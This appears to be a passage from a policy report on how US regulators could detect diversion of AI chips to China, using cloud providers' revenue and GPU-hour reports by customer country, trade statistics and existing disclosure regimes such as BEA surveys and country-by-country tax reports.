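Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the US blacklist, shows how hard it can be to decide which country a customer belongs to, even without proof of deception. It split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023 and quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through Inspur's American subsidiary, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Nvidia said that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company based outside China and had no shareholders in China. Tom's Hardware reported that former US officials argued Megaspeed's links to China should have ruled out the sales anyway.

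If Nvidia was right about the shareholders, the ultimate-parent rule would not count Megaspeed as Chinese, and a US provider renting computing power to it would have reported the revenue under another country. As with Aivres's other buyers, Megaspeed's own report about its customers would be more likely to show the Chinese use, but only if Megaspeed reported honestly.

Tracing a company's owners can take specialists a long time. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates sanctions evasion and did the analysis for CBS News, published a report on smuggling routes in September 2026. One of the routes it describes is the ownership structure behind a single importer of $4.6 billion in chips (C4ADS, 2026). A small cloud provider could not do such work for every customer. The people who set up shell companies can also replace them cheaply. Tom's Hardware, citing an earlier *New York Times*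 investigation, described Chinese buyers who set up new companies to trade in advanced hardware and ran each one until the US government blacklisted it.

Providers would do better to look for customers whose contracts make little sense for their size. RiCloud's age and Agencia's profit are both easy to find. Agencia made a profit of $609,000 last year, according to Deutscher, and has signed a lease worth nearly 200 times that. There may be an innocent explanation, such as new investors or a change of business, and the published accounts do not show that anyone in China will use the servers. But a provider could check a customer's age and profit in an afternoon. If it still couldn't establish who was behind the contract, it could put the revenue in the unknown row instead of under Taiwan.

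### Resellers

Resellers can get around ownership tests without false paperwork. NauNau Japan, for example, may really be a Tokyo company with Japanese owners. If so, every rule except the user rule would count Datasection's revenue from it as Japanese, even if Tencent uses the chips.

The two-column report would catch this only if NauNau also had to file. Any reporting duty on foreign buyers should therefore include firms that own no chips and only re-rent capacity they lease from others. Such firms are easy to set up and may have no business with Nvidia or any American supplier, so BIS would find them the hardest part of the chain to reach.

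Alternatively, the owner could report on the reseller's behalf. NauNau would tell Datasection what share of the capacity went to customers from each country, without naming them, and Datasection would divide its revenue among those countries in the same proportions. In a chain of resellers, each would pass its percentages to the one above it. This would keep customer lists private, which resellers worry about, though a reseller with only one client would have to reveal that client's country. Nvidia's estimate for its Taiwanese customers is already a rough version of this calculation, made by a company at the top of the chain about buyers further down.

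Since November, an owner that learns a large Chinese company is behind its Japanese customer may need a licence to continue, so owners may not want to ask. BIS has warned exporters against deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but has trouble proving that anyone has done so. A reporting form would at least make the owner choose how to enter the NauNau revenue. The owner could write "China" and invite a question about its licence, write "unknown" next to 90% of its revenue, or write "Japan" and risk making a false statement to the government.

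## What revenue figures reveal about chip use and diversion

Once a provider has assigned its revenue to countries, BIS still has to work out how many chips the money paid for. It needs the price of a GPU-hour, the 8,760 hours in a year, and the share of those hours for which customers pay:

Chips in use = annual revenue ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760 × share of hours billed)

An H100 rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year, so $1 billion would pay for a year's rental of about 42,000 chips. That price comes from an index of completed rentals at specialist AI cloud firms in mid-October 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the median advertised price that week, $3.53 an hour, $1 billion would pay for about 32,000 chips.

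Other prices give very different results. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Nebius, a specialist cloud provider, has charged $4.50 for an H100 without a long contract since October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid H100s at $5.97. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November market estimates for the newer Blackwell chips.

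| Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | Chips for $1 billion a year, billed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 67,000 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 49,000 |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 42,000 |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | 32,000 |
| H100, Nebius list price, October 2026 | $4.50 | 25,000 |
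| H100, Amazon prepaid, October 2026 | $5.97 | 19,000 |
| B200, market estimate, November 2026 | $9.52 | 12,000 |
| B300, market estimate, November 2026 | $10.85 | 10,500 |

The highest result is more than six times the lowest, and BIS could not work out from a revenue total alone which price applied.

### Why the same revenue can mean different numbers of chips

Revenue is a better guide to computing power than to the number of chips, because newer chips cost more to rent but also do more work. The 12,000 B200s in the table, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, provide about 30,000 H100-equivalents, while the same money would rent 42,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour. At that price, King's lower bound for Chinese rentals, 670,000 H100-equivalents, would generate about $16 billion in revenue a year.

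Contract pricing is a bigger problem. A customer that signed for a year in March 2026 pays 38% more per H100 than one that signed the previous October, so judging by revenue, it would look 38% larger with the same number of chips. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often sign for five to seven years, and large customers usually negotiate discounts, so their prices may be far from any in the table.

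Price rises can also look like growth in chip use. When Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, revenue from any customer paying that price would have risen 17% with no extra chips. BIS could correct for some of this with a published price index, such as the one in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines listed prices with surveys of contract prices. But an index covers the whole market, and the price in one large Chinese contract may be different.

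Many bills also cover more than chips. Large cloud companies sell H100s in packages of eight with ordinary processors, memory and support, while specialists include few extras, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026). This partly explains why IntuitionLabs found H100 prices ranging from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace, to $6.98 at Microsoft. At those prices, $1 billion in annual revenue could mean 77,000 H100s rented all year, or 16,000. Storage and software on the same bill would make estimates of chip numbers even less accurate.

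Lease revenue is even harder to interpret, because the hourly price per chip depends on the length of the lease. RiCloud's contract with Agencia, a former whisky importer, covers 300 servers with B300 chips for $120 million. If each server holds eight chips, that is $50,000 per chip, or $5.71 an hour over one year and $1.14 over five. Someone who leases bare servers may also have to pay for the building and electricity, which a cloud price includes.

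When a customer leases a whole building for its own chips, the landlord earns revenue without supplying any chips. If the formula included DigiCo's rent from Datasection, BIS would double-count chips that Datasection was already reporting.

Customers who buy access to a finished AI model usually pay by the amount of text it processes and generates. The price includes the cost of developing the model, and many customers may share the same chips. The formula doesn't work for this revenue, so it needs to be reported separately.

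Datasection's accounts allow a rough test of estimating chip use from revenue. In the year to March 2026 it earned about $197 million from NauNau. At Nebius's B200 price of $8.50 an hour, that would pay for about 2,600 chips running all year. Even at $3 an hour it would pay for only about 7,500, although NauNau's client had reportedly contracted for a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells. A big discount may explain some of the difference. Datasection's revenue also grew more than elevenfold that year, so many of the chips probably came into use partway through it. Quarterly reports would reduce the error from this timing.

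### Adding GPU-hours by chip model

Epoch AI has a similar problem when it estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold. It splits Nvidia's quarterly AI revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. It can check the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025.

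Cloud companies don't publish comparable details about their Chinese customers, so BIS would have to ask for them. If each provider reported GPU-hours for every chip model, BIS would no longer need to know the price:

Chips in use = GPU-hours ÷ (8,760 × share of hours billed)

Suppose a provider reports $1 billion in annual revenue from China, made up of 100 million H100-hours at $2.35 per hour, 80 million B200-hours at $8.50 per hour, and $85 million for storage and software. If customers paid for the chips every hour of the year, they had about 11,400 H100s and 9,100 B200s, or roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents. Because this estimate uses reported chip-hours, it avoids the price differences that made the dollar estimate so uncertain.

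The number of chips remains uncertain, because 80 million B200-hours could also mean 18,300 chips for half the year. Quarterly reports would reduce this uncertainty. Customers pay for reserved chips even when the chips are idle, so GPU-hours measure how much computing power a customer could use. Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audits would come closer to measuring how much it actually used.

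BIS could also check the average price that the two columns imply. If a provider seemed to be renting out B200s for 30 cents an hour, it would have made a mistake, given someone a very unusual discount or invented some of the hours.

### Looking for missing chips

Diverted chips generate no reported rental revenue, so BIS could look for them by comparing a country's reported revenue with the number of chips that should be generating it.

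Suppose a country is known to have 100,000 H100s, and customers rent each one for 80% of the year at $2.50 an hour, a price between the March contract price and the October price for completed rentals. Each chip should earn $17,520 a year, for a total of about $1.75 billion. If the owners report only $1.2 billion, the missing $550 million equals a year's revenue from about 31,500 chips.

For this comparison, a firm with data centres in Malaysia and Japan would have to break down its revenue by chip location as well as by customer country.

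There are several innocent explanations for such a gap:

| Explanation | What would account for the whole gap | How BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| Owners use some chips themselves | 31,500 chips in their own use | Records of the work, and electricity use |
| Some chips are idle | 31,500 chips in storage or waiting for power | A visit to the site |
| Customers pay for fewer hours | 55% of hours billed | GPU-hours |
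| Prices are lower | An average of $1.71 an hour | GPU-hours and revenue together |
| Some chips have legally left the country | 31,500 chips re-exported | Export permits and the buyers' records |

Low prices could account for the whole gap. The $1.71 in the table is almost exactly what customers on one-year contracts were paying in October 2025, so owners who signed most of their contracts then would report about $1.2 billion even with every chip still in place. GPU-hours would show which explanation is right, because owners would report about 700 million hours if prices were low, but only 480 million if prices were normal and chips were missing or idle.

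A company's use of its own chips is harder to check because no customer is billed for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chip ownership but not use, so BIS would have to ask the owners. Electricity use can support their answers, since working chips draw a lot of power.

Electricity use can't distinguish idle chips from missing ones, and idle stockpiles can be very large. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. At Nebius's list price of $5.40 an hour, with 80% of hours billed, renting out that many chips would bring in more than $22 billion a year. Leaving them idle would make reported revenue fall short of expected revenue by that amount, even if no one had hidden them.

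One way to locate a chip remotely is to time its answer to a signal from a computer at a known location, because a fast answer means the chip must be nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly but note that it reveals little about chips in warehouses, which aren't yet running. Inspectors may have to open the crates. They also need to switch on some of the machines and check the credentials of visitors and staff. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm, and the dummy servers carried serial-number stickers.

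### How many chips should be there

The comparison also depends on the 100,000 figure being right. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Most owners don't have to keep an inventory for BIS, but members of the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

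Customs records are another source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses them to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power. But customs codes are broad, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* cautions that the codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

Some imports may also only be passing through. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and related hardware in the first four months of 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024. Some of this may have gone into servers for other countries. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, noted that Super Micro's new plant in Johor could ship up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles racks there. If BIS expected all those imports to generate rental revenue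 in Malaysia, it would find a large gap between imports and revenue that had nothing to do with smuggling.

### How large a diversion would stand out

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to 660,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate was lower, at 378,000 chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 for 2024 alone (CNAS, 2025).

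The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method to estimate how many smuggled chips dealers resell inside China. All three also depend on a guess about how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Epoch AI estimates that public cases account for about a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

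A diversion of 31,500 chips would be about 7% of Epoch AI's total. BIS could detect one that size in a single country only if it knew other numbers, such as price and utilization, precisely enough. Suppose the average price is between $2.25 and $2.75 per GPU-hour and customers pay for 70% to 90% of the hours. Then 100,000 chips could legitimately earn from $1.38 billion to $2.17 billion a year. If 21,000 of them were diverted, expected revenue would fall only to the bottom of that range, so BIS might not notice. If companies reported GPU-hours instead of revenue, price wouldn't matter, and the number of chips that could be diverted unnoticed would fall to about 12,500.

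Most known smuggling cases involve fewer than 12,500 chips. Of the 12 alleged diversions in Epoch AI's table, only two involve more: Super Micro, with about 80,000 chips, and Megaspeed, with about 50,000. Those two account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the table. Revenue totals would therefore not reveal most smugglers, but they might reveal the few who move most of the chips, provided the chips had first been counted in a country where their owners report.

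BIS could find smaller diversions by looking at individual companies. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed had rented out all 136,000 for 80% of the year, it would have reported about 950 million GPU-hours, compared with about 600 million for 86,000 chips.

A 37% shortfall would be hard to explain by ordinary changes in demand. But it wouldn't prove that the missing chips went to China, since some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. In this case, Nvidia found the gap through inspections, without a revenue report.

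### What trade records have found

The closest precedent is *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, which compared Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling would produce this pattern. An exporter in Malaysia has good reason to disguise AI chips, particularly since the country began requiring permits for them in 2025. An importer in China has less reason to, because selling the chips there is legal. In the Super Micro case, $2.5 billion paid for about 80,000 chips. At the same price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's total.

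It is strong evidence, but not proof. Two countries can record the same shipment differently, for example when servers made in Malaysia reach China through a third country. Some of the servers also may not have contained controlled chips.

A similar mismatch in the trade in chipmaking machines has an innocent explanation. China imported about $2 billion of these machines directly from the United States in 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, yet the three largest US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in revenue in China in their 2025 fiscal years. China's imports from Singapore and Malaysia had risen sharply, which an analyst quoted in *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* attributed mainly to the toolmakers' expanding factories in the region.

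Records of individual shipments provide clearer evidence, but on a smaller scale. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth only about $13.4 million, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, and a careful smuggler would not have mentioned them.

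Customs officers can open shipments to check what is inside. In June 2026, Malaysian customs at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers with AI chips that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Four months later, officers stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million and labelled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

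A rental report would almost certainly have missed both. If each of the 72 servers held eight H100s, they would have earned about $10 million a year under the earlier example's assumptions, or 0.6% of the country's expected revenue. The servers were also only passing through Malaysia, so they might never have been counted in the country's expected total.

### Smugglers who file nothing, or file false reports

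A smuggler who files no rental report still leaves a record with the server maker, which has an invoice and a delivery address. Exporters must also give the government details of shipments from the United States in advance. BIS could compare the buyers in these records with the firms that filed rental reports, and ask the buyers that didn't file where their chips are.

Revenue reporting would work best for large direct buyers. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't need a US export filing, although the November 2026 rule now requires a licence or a report for it. If the buyer was a shell company, BIS may find that it closed months ago.

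Smuggled chips can also become visible in China, where dealers have to advertise to find customers. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the *New York Times* counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI has made two estimates of smuggling that don't depend on smugglers reporting anything. Its resale estimate, based on seller counts like these and typical order sizes, was about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate from known diversions was about 530,000.

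A smuggler that invented rentals to hide 31,500 missing chips would need to report about $550 million a year in false revenue, along with a matching number of false GPU-hours. If it claimed that the revenue came from a reseller, the reseller's own report should show the same capacity, unless the two had coordinated their reports.

It would be much easier to claim that the chips were idle or in the company's own use, because neither requires a customer or a payment. The alleged Super Micro smugglers said the servers were in storage, but according to prosecutors, the company that received them couldn't have stored or used so many. BIS could test such a claim by asking for the warehouse lease or the electricity contract. Running 50,000 AI chips takes tens of megawatts of power, and the local utility would know whether it was supplying that much.

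## Precedents in financial, trade and export reporting

Large US cloud providers already have to report their quarterly revenue from cloud customers in each foreign country to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles US economic statistics. They report it on a survey called form BE-125. But the survey leaves out sales through providers' foreign subsidiaries, and it combines revenue from AI chips with revenue from web hosting and app-store fees. Reporting country totals would therefore be a small addition to an existing form for providers' direct sales, but a new duty for sales through foreign subsidiaries.

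Suppose a US provider earns $400 million from Chinese companies in one quarter. The American parent bills $100 million to customers in Beijing, and a subsidiary in Singapore bills $300 million to customers in Shanghai. A total by customer country would show $400 million for China, but no existing report would include that figure.

### The quarterly survey of services trade

BEA runs the survey under the International Investment and Trade in Services Survey Act. Companies that BEA contacts must file if they sell more than $6 million of services and intellectual property to foreigners in a year, according to the filing notice, BEA's *Quarterly Survey of Transactions in Selected Services and Intellectual Property* (2026). At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour per H100, $6 million pays for about 250 H100s for a year, so the threshold is low enough to include any rental of much interest to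 BIS.

Reports are due 30 days after the end of each quarter, or 45 days for the last quarter of a company's financial year. A new Chinese contract that starts in January should therefore appear in a report to BEA by the end of April.

On BEA's *Quarterly Survey of Transactions in Selected Services and Intellectual Property* (2025), a company fills in a separate schedule for each type of service, with one row per country and columns for sales to its foreign affiliates, to its foreign parent's group and to unrelated customers. Cloud computing and data storage has its own code, 12.2, which BEA created in a 2016 revision that divided computer services into three categories.

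The provider in the example would enter $100 million under China, in the column for unrelated customers. It would do so even if the chips were in Malaysia, because companies must report services regardless of where they perform them.

Code 12.2 covers much more than renting AI chips. It also includes web hosting, streaming, data entry, scanning paper documents and some of the fees that app stores earn from selling other companies' software. If a provider's China figure rose by $50 million, BEA could not tell from the form whether a Chinese company had rented thousands of chips or Chinese developers had sold more phone games.

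#### Sales through foreign subsidiaries

The $300 million that the Singapore subsidiary billed would not appear under China. The survey measures trade between the United States and the rest of the world, so BEA tells companies to leave out transactions between their foreign affiliates and other foreigners, such as a sale from Singapore to Shanghai. If the subsidiary paid its parent $90 million for technology and support, the parent would report $90 million in sales to Singapore, in the column for affiliates.

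This gap is probably very large. American companies' majority-owned foreign subsidiaries supplied $2.11 trillion of services to foreign customers in 2022, more than twice that year's US services exports (Stein, Johns and colleagues, *U.S. International Services*, 2024). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the subsidiaries' figure includes retail and wholesale business (BEA, *U.S. International Services*, 2025).

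Microsoft earned about $120 billion outside the United States in the year to June 2024. Total US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services were $90.8 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Exports of Services* (2025). Some of Microsoft's revenue belongs in other trade categories, such as software licences and devices, but its foreign revenue could hardly exceed that whole category unless much of it went through foreign subsidiaries.

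Sales to affiliates also distort the country figures. Stein and colleagues report that 54% of US exports of digitally deliverable services in 2023 went to affiliates. Ireland, with about 5 million people, bought more of these services than any other country. Many American technology companies run their European business from there, so the Irish figure presumably includes a good deal of computing and software for customers elsewhere.

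BEA collects information on foreign subsidiaries in separate surveys of American companies' investments abroad. The published results group sales by the subsidiary's country and by whether the customer is in that country, another foreign country or the United States. The $300 million would therefore be included in the Singapore subsidiary's sales to "other foreign markets", together with its sales to customers in India or Australia.

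At least one of those surveys has covered cloud revenue specifically. *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a draft from the International Monetary Fund for official statisticians, describes how BEA took its definition of cloud services from its 2019 survey of investment abroad. BEA later compared the cloud revenue companies reported in that survey with estimates by the International Data Corporation, a market research firm. BEA found the commercial estimates reliable and has used them since 2022 to measure the total output of US cloud companies.

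So BEA has company-level figures for cloud revenue from the parent companies and, at least for some years, from their subsidiaries. It lacks the customer's country for the subsidiaries' sales, which may well include most sales to Chinese customers.

#### Whose country counts

BE-125 assigns a sale to the country where the foreign customer is located, which is close to the contracting-company rule. If a Shenzhen group rented cloud computing through its Singapore subsidiary, the provider would report the sale under Singapore. If the group rented through a subsidiary in California, the sale would be between two US residents and the provider would not report it.

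When a sale goes through an intermediary, the seller reports the country of whoever it expects to receive payment from. Suppose a US provider rents chips to a Tokyo reseller, which rents them to Tencent. The provider expects payment from the reseller, so it reports a sale to Japan. The reseller does not have to report to BEA, because it is Japanese and not a US person. The rule is clear and companies can apply it using their invoices, but the result would be as misleading as a country total without a column for resale.

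Offshore registration can also affect the figures. China and the British islands in the Caribbean, which include the Cayman Islands, each received 4.9% of US commercial services exports in 2024, according to the US International Trade Commission's *U.S. Cross-Border Services Trade*. Most of the Caribbean trade is probably in financial services for investment funds. But if Tencent's Cayman parent company signed a cloud contract directly, the sale could well be recorded there too.

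Statisticians have considered tracking cloud services more closely and have mostly decided against it. The IMF draft describes users who pay a company's headquarters in one country for computing that a subsidiary supplies from another. Ideally, official statistics would record an import from the country with the data centre. The draft recommends recording the actual payments instead, because the place where data is processed often changes and even providers can't easily determine it. It adds that several billing centres in Luxembourg invoice for cloud services although the companies have no headquarters there.

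The difficulty is much smaller for AI chips on long contracts than for ordinary cloud services, which can move between data centres from one minute to the next. Datasection knows that its chips are in Osaka and Sydney, and a customer that has reserved 10,000 of them will know too.

#### Long contracts and leases

The largest Chinese rentals may not count as cloud services. The IMF draft defines cloud computing as computing on demand and distinguishes it from services under fixed-term contracts, such as annual agreements. Under the new international standards, a customer with a long contract for a dedicated server counts as the server's economic owner if it bears the operating risk. The contract is then a financial lease, and the payments do not count as payments for computer services.

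A statistician could reasonably classify some of the five-to-seven-year Chinese contracts in Southeast Asia as leases, particularly if a customer had a whole cluster to itself and had to pay whether or not it used the chips.

The current BE-125 form already has a separate code for operational leasing, code 24, which covers rentals of computer equipment. RiCloud's $120 million lease of servers to Agencia, the former whisky importer, would probably be reported under that code, with Taiwan as the country. If RiCloud accounted for it as a capital lease, meaning one that resembles a purchase on credit, the form would exclude it.

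RiCloud might also not have received the survey. It was incorporated only in 2025, and companies that BEA doesn't contact have no duty to file. A regime for finding diverted chips would need to make every firm above the threshold report, whether or not BEA contacts it, because the newest firms are among the most worth examining.

#### What the public can see

BEA publishes its most detailed annual statistics on services trade each July, so a contract that began in January 2026 would first appear in them in July 2027. The tables break down trade by type of service for 90 countries and give only a total for another 147, according to BEA (2025).

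Even for China, for which it publishes detailed figures, BEA may have to withhold the ones that matter. Company reports are confidential by law, which limits how much detail BEA can publish (BEA, 2025). Where a figure would reveal an individual company's data, the tables show "(D)" instead.

When BEA hides one figure, it often has to hide another. Suppose US companies sold $3 billion of computer services to China, made up of $1.2 billion for software, $1 billion for cloud services and $0.8 billion for other computer services. If BEA replaced only the cloud figure with a "(D)", anyone could recover it by subtracting the other two from the total, so BEA would have to hide one of those as well. If it hid the figure for other computer services, readers would know only that cloud sales were between zero and $1.8 billion.

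Stein and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate ranges for countries with hidden figures. They add up the visible services to get a lower bound, then add the largest possible value of the hidden ones to get an upper bound. They found that the hidden amounts were usually small compared with the total. This is reassuring when studying all digital trade with China, but it doesn't help measure the hidden amounts.

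USITC's *Electronic services*, a chart of US exports from 2012 to 2016, carries a note that the figures are too low because BEA suppressed data for China in all five years. BEA suppressed data for Canada and the European Union in only one year each. Suppression is more likely for cloud services, which are a narrower category with fewer large sellers.

Total US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services are so large that even a big chip rental would be hard to spot in them. If Tencent rented 100,000 chips from Oracle for $3 an hour each, it would pay about $2.6 billion a year. That is less than 3% of those exports, which grew by $12.3 billion in 2024 for all reasons combined. *Estimating Digital Product Trade through Corporate Revenue Data* (2023) used companies' revenues to estimate trade in cloud computing and similar products because it found official statistics too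 coarse.

BEA's procedures also suit economic statistics better than investigations. When a company reports late, BEA estimates its sales from its earlier reports and the growth of similar companies, then divides the estimate among countries in the same proportions as the sales other companies reported. This works well for a national total, but if the late company had just signed its first large Chinese contract, the estimate would not reflect it.

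The survey has served BEA's purpose of measuring the trade balance and helping calculate gross domestic product. Every five years BEA also runs a broader benchmark survey. The 2017 benchmark survey applied to every US company with such transactions, and those with more than $2 million in sales had to break them down by service and country, according to BEA (2018). The results can take years to reach the published statistics. BEA added findings from the 2022 benchmark survey in 2025 and revised figures as far back as 2018.

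#### What BEA would have to add

BEA could separate AI chips from other cloud services fairly easily, because it has split the computer category before. It could also add a column for customers that rent the capacity to others.

Reporting by ultimate parent would take more work, but BEA's statistics on foreign-owned companies in the United States already use the country of the "ultimate beneficial owner", the person or company at the top of the ownership chain. BEA would therefore class RiCloud as Chinese-owned if its Shenzhen parent has no controlling owner elsewhere. Companies now report their own owners to BEA, but a cloud report would require them to report their customers' owners.

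Including foreign subsidiaries' sales by customer country would be the larger change. Parent companies already collect revenue figures from these subsidiaries for their accounts and for BEA's investment surveys, so they would be asking for one more breakdown. Reporting GPU-hours would be new, because BE-125 collects only dollar amounts.

None of these additions would cover foreign buyers such as Indosat or Datasection. The Survey Act's confidentiality rules also keep BIS from simply looking up the China figure in a provider's filing, even though BIS and the agency that collects the filings are both part of the Commerce Department.

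### Company accounts

Company accounts are public but contain very little about China. The US accounting standard on segment reporting, ASC 280, requires listed companies to disclose revenue from their home country and from all foreign countries combined. They must list a foreign country separately only if revenue from it is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Companies can choose how to assign revenue to countries but must explain their method.

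The four big US providers use this freedom differently, and none of the most recent breakdowns described here gives a separate figure for cloud sales to China:

- **Amazon** listed the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and the rest of the world in its accounts for 2024.
- **Microsoft** listed only the United States and "other countries" for the year to June 2025.
- **Alphabet**, Google's parent, divided its 2024 revenue into the United States and three large regions, one of which was Asia-Pacific.
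- **Oracle** has listed countries that provide more than 3% of its revenue, and China has not been among them.

Amazon's method would be particularly misleading for the provider in the example. It assigns cloud revenue to the country of the Amazon company that makes the sale. The $100 million from Beijing would count as American revenue, while the $300 million would count as Singaporean revenue and be included in the total for the rest of the world.

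Cloud providers don't report revenue by customer country mainly because the amounts are too small to be material to shareholders. Microsoft earned $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so even $3 billion from Chinese cloud customers would be about 1% of its revenue. But that would be enough to rent more than 100,000 H100s for a year, which would matter a great deal to BIS.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that China provided about 1.5% of the company's revenue. That would have been roughly $3.7 billion a year, covering everything from Windows to cloud services. Smith's answer doesn't show how Microsoft counts Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it suggests that a first version of the country total is feasible.

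The standard has been more useful for chips than for cloud services, because China was a large enough market for Nvidia to report it separately. It also requires companies to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, but not to name the customer. A small US-listed cloud provider with a single large Chinese customer would therefore have to disclose that the customer existed.

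### Country-by-country tax reports

Tax authorities could not tell from ordinary accounts whether multinational companies were moving profits to low-tax countries. In 2015 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on a standard report. In it, multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million list their revenue, profit, taxes, employees and physical assets for each country where they operate.

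American groups file the US version, Form 8975, with their tax returns if their revenue was at least $850 million in the previous year. The Internal Revenue Service shares the reports with tax authorities in partner countries, under agreements that keep them confidential.

These reports include the foreign subsidiaries that BE-125 leaves out, but they assign revenue to the country where each subsidiary pays tax. The $300 million would be counted in the group's Singapore revenue, along with the subsidiary's sales to everyone else, and the $100 million in its American revenue. If a provider had no subsidiary in China, its report could have no row for China even if it earned billions from Chinese customers.

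The European Union now requires a public version from large groups, including foreign ones with sizeable subsidiaries or branches in the EU. For companies that use calendar years, the first reports cover 2025 and are due by the end of 2026. Companies must list each EU country separately, as well as countries on the EU's lists of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. They can combine all other countries into a single total, so China's figures normally don't appear separately. They can also delay publishing commercially sensitive information for up to five years, a compromise that regulators could also use for cloud reports.

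Of the reporting regimes, country-by-country reporting has the best evidence of what disclosure achieves. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with similar companies just below it. The reporting companies' effective tax rates (tax as a share of profit) rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points. The evidence that they had stopped moving profits between countries was weaker.

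European banks had to publish similar information earlier. *Financial Transparency to the Rescue* (Overesch and Wolff, 2021) found that these banks' tax payments rose compared with those of unaffected banks, especially among those operating in tax havens.

Both results suggest that companies change their behaviour when they must disclose a pattern they would rather not explain. Joshi's result is more encouraging for confidential reports to BIS, because only tax officials could see the figures. But those officials could also audit a company and demand more tax. A cloud provider would have less to fear from reporting its total revenue from China if its rentals were legal and BIS could not act against them.

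Companies can also change their operations to make their reports look better. De Simone and Olbert (2022), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, found that reporting companies increased investment and employment in European countries with favourable tax rules. A subsidiary that reports large profits looks less suspicious if it has staff and equipment. Chinese groups could similarly give their Singapore subsidiaries offices and engineers so that providers had better grounds for treating them as Singaporean, though the ultimate-parent rule would still count them as Chinese.

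### Business with Iran

Section 13(r) of the Securities Exchange Act is the clearest US example of a revenue disclosure that Congress required for foreign policy reasons. Since 2013, companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, have had to disclose certain dealings with Iran and with people under US sanctions for terrorism or weapons proliferation. They must describe the activity, state the revenue and profit from it, and say whether they intend to continue.

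The disclosures are public. The company also sends the SEC a separate notice, which the SEC passes to the president and to committees in Congress. The president must then start an investigation and decide within 180 days whether to impose sanctions, which is a more direct link between a revenue figure and government action than in any other regime here.

The duty has no minimum amount and covers affiliates' dealings. In 2013 Hilton reported that an Iranian government delegation had spent one night at a Hilton hotel in Nigeria, and that the hotel received about $5,300. Investigators probably learned little from this. A cloud report with no minimum would have the same problem on a larger scale, since almost every provider has some Chinese customers.

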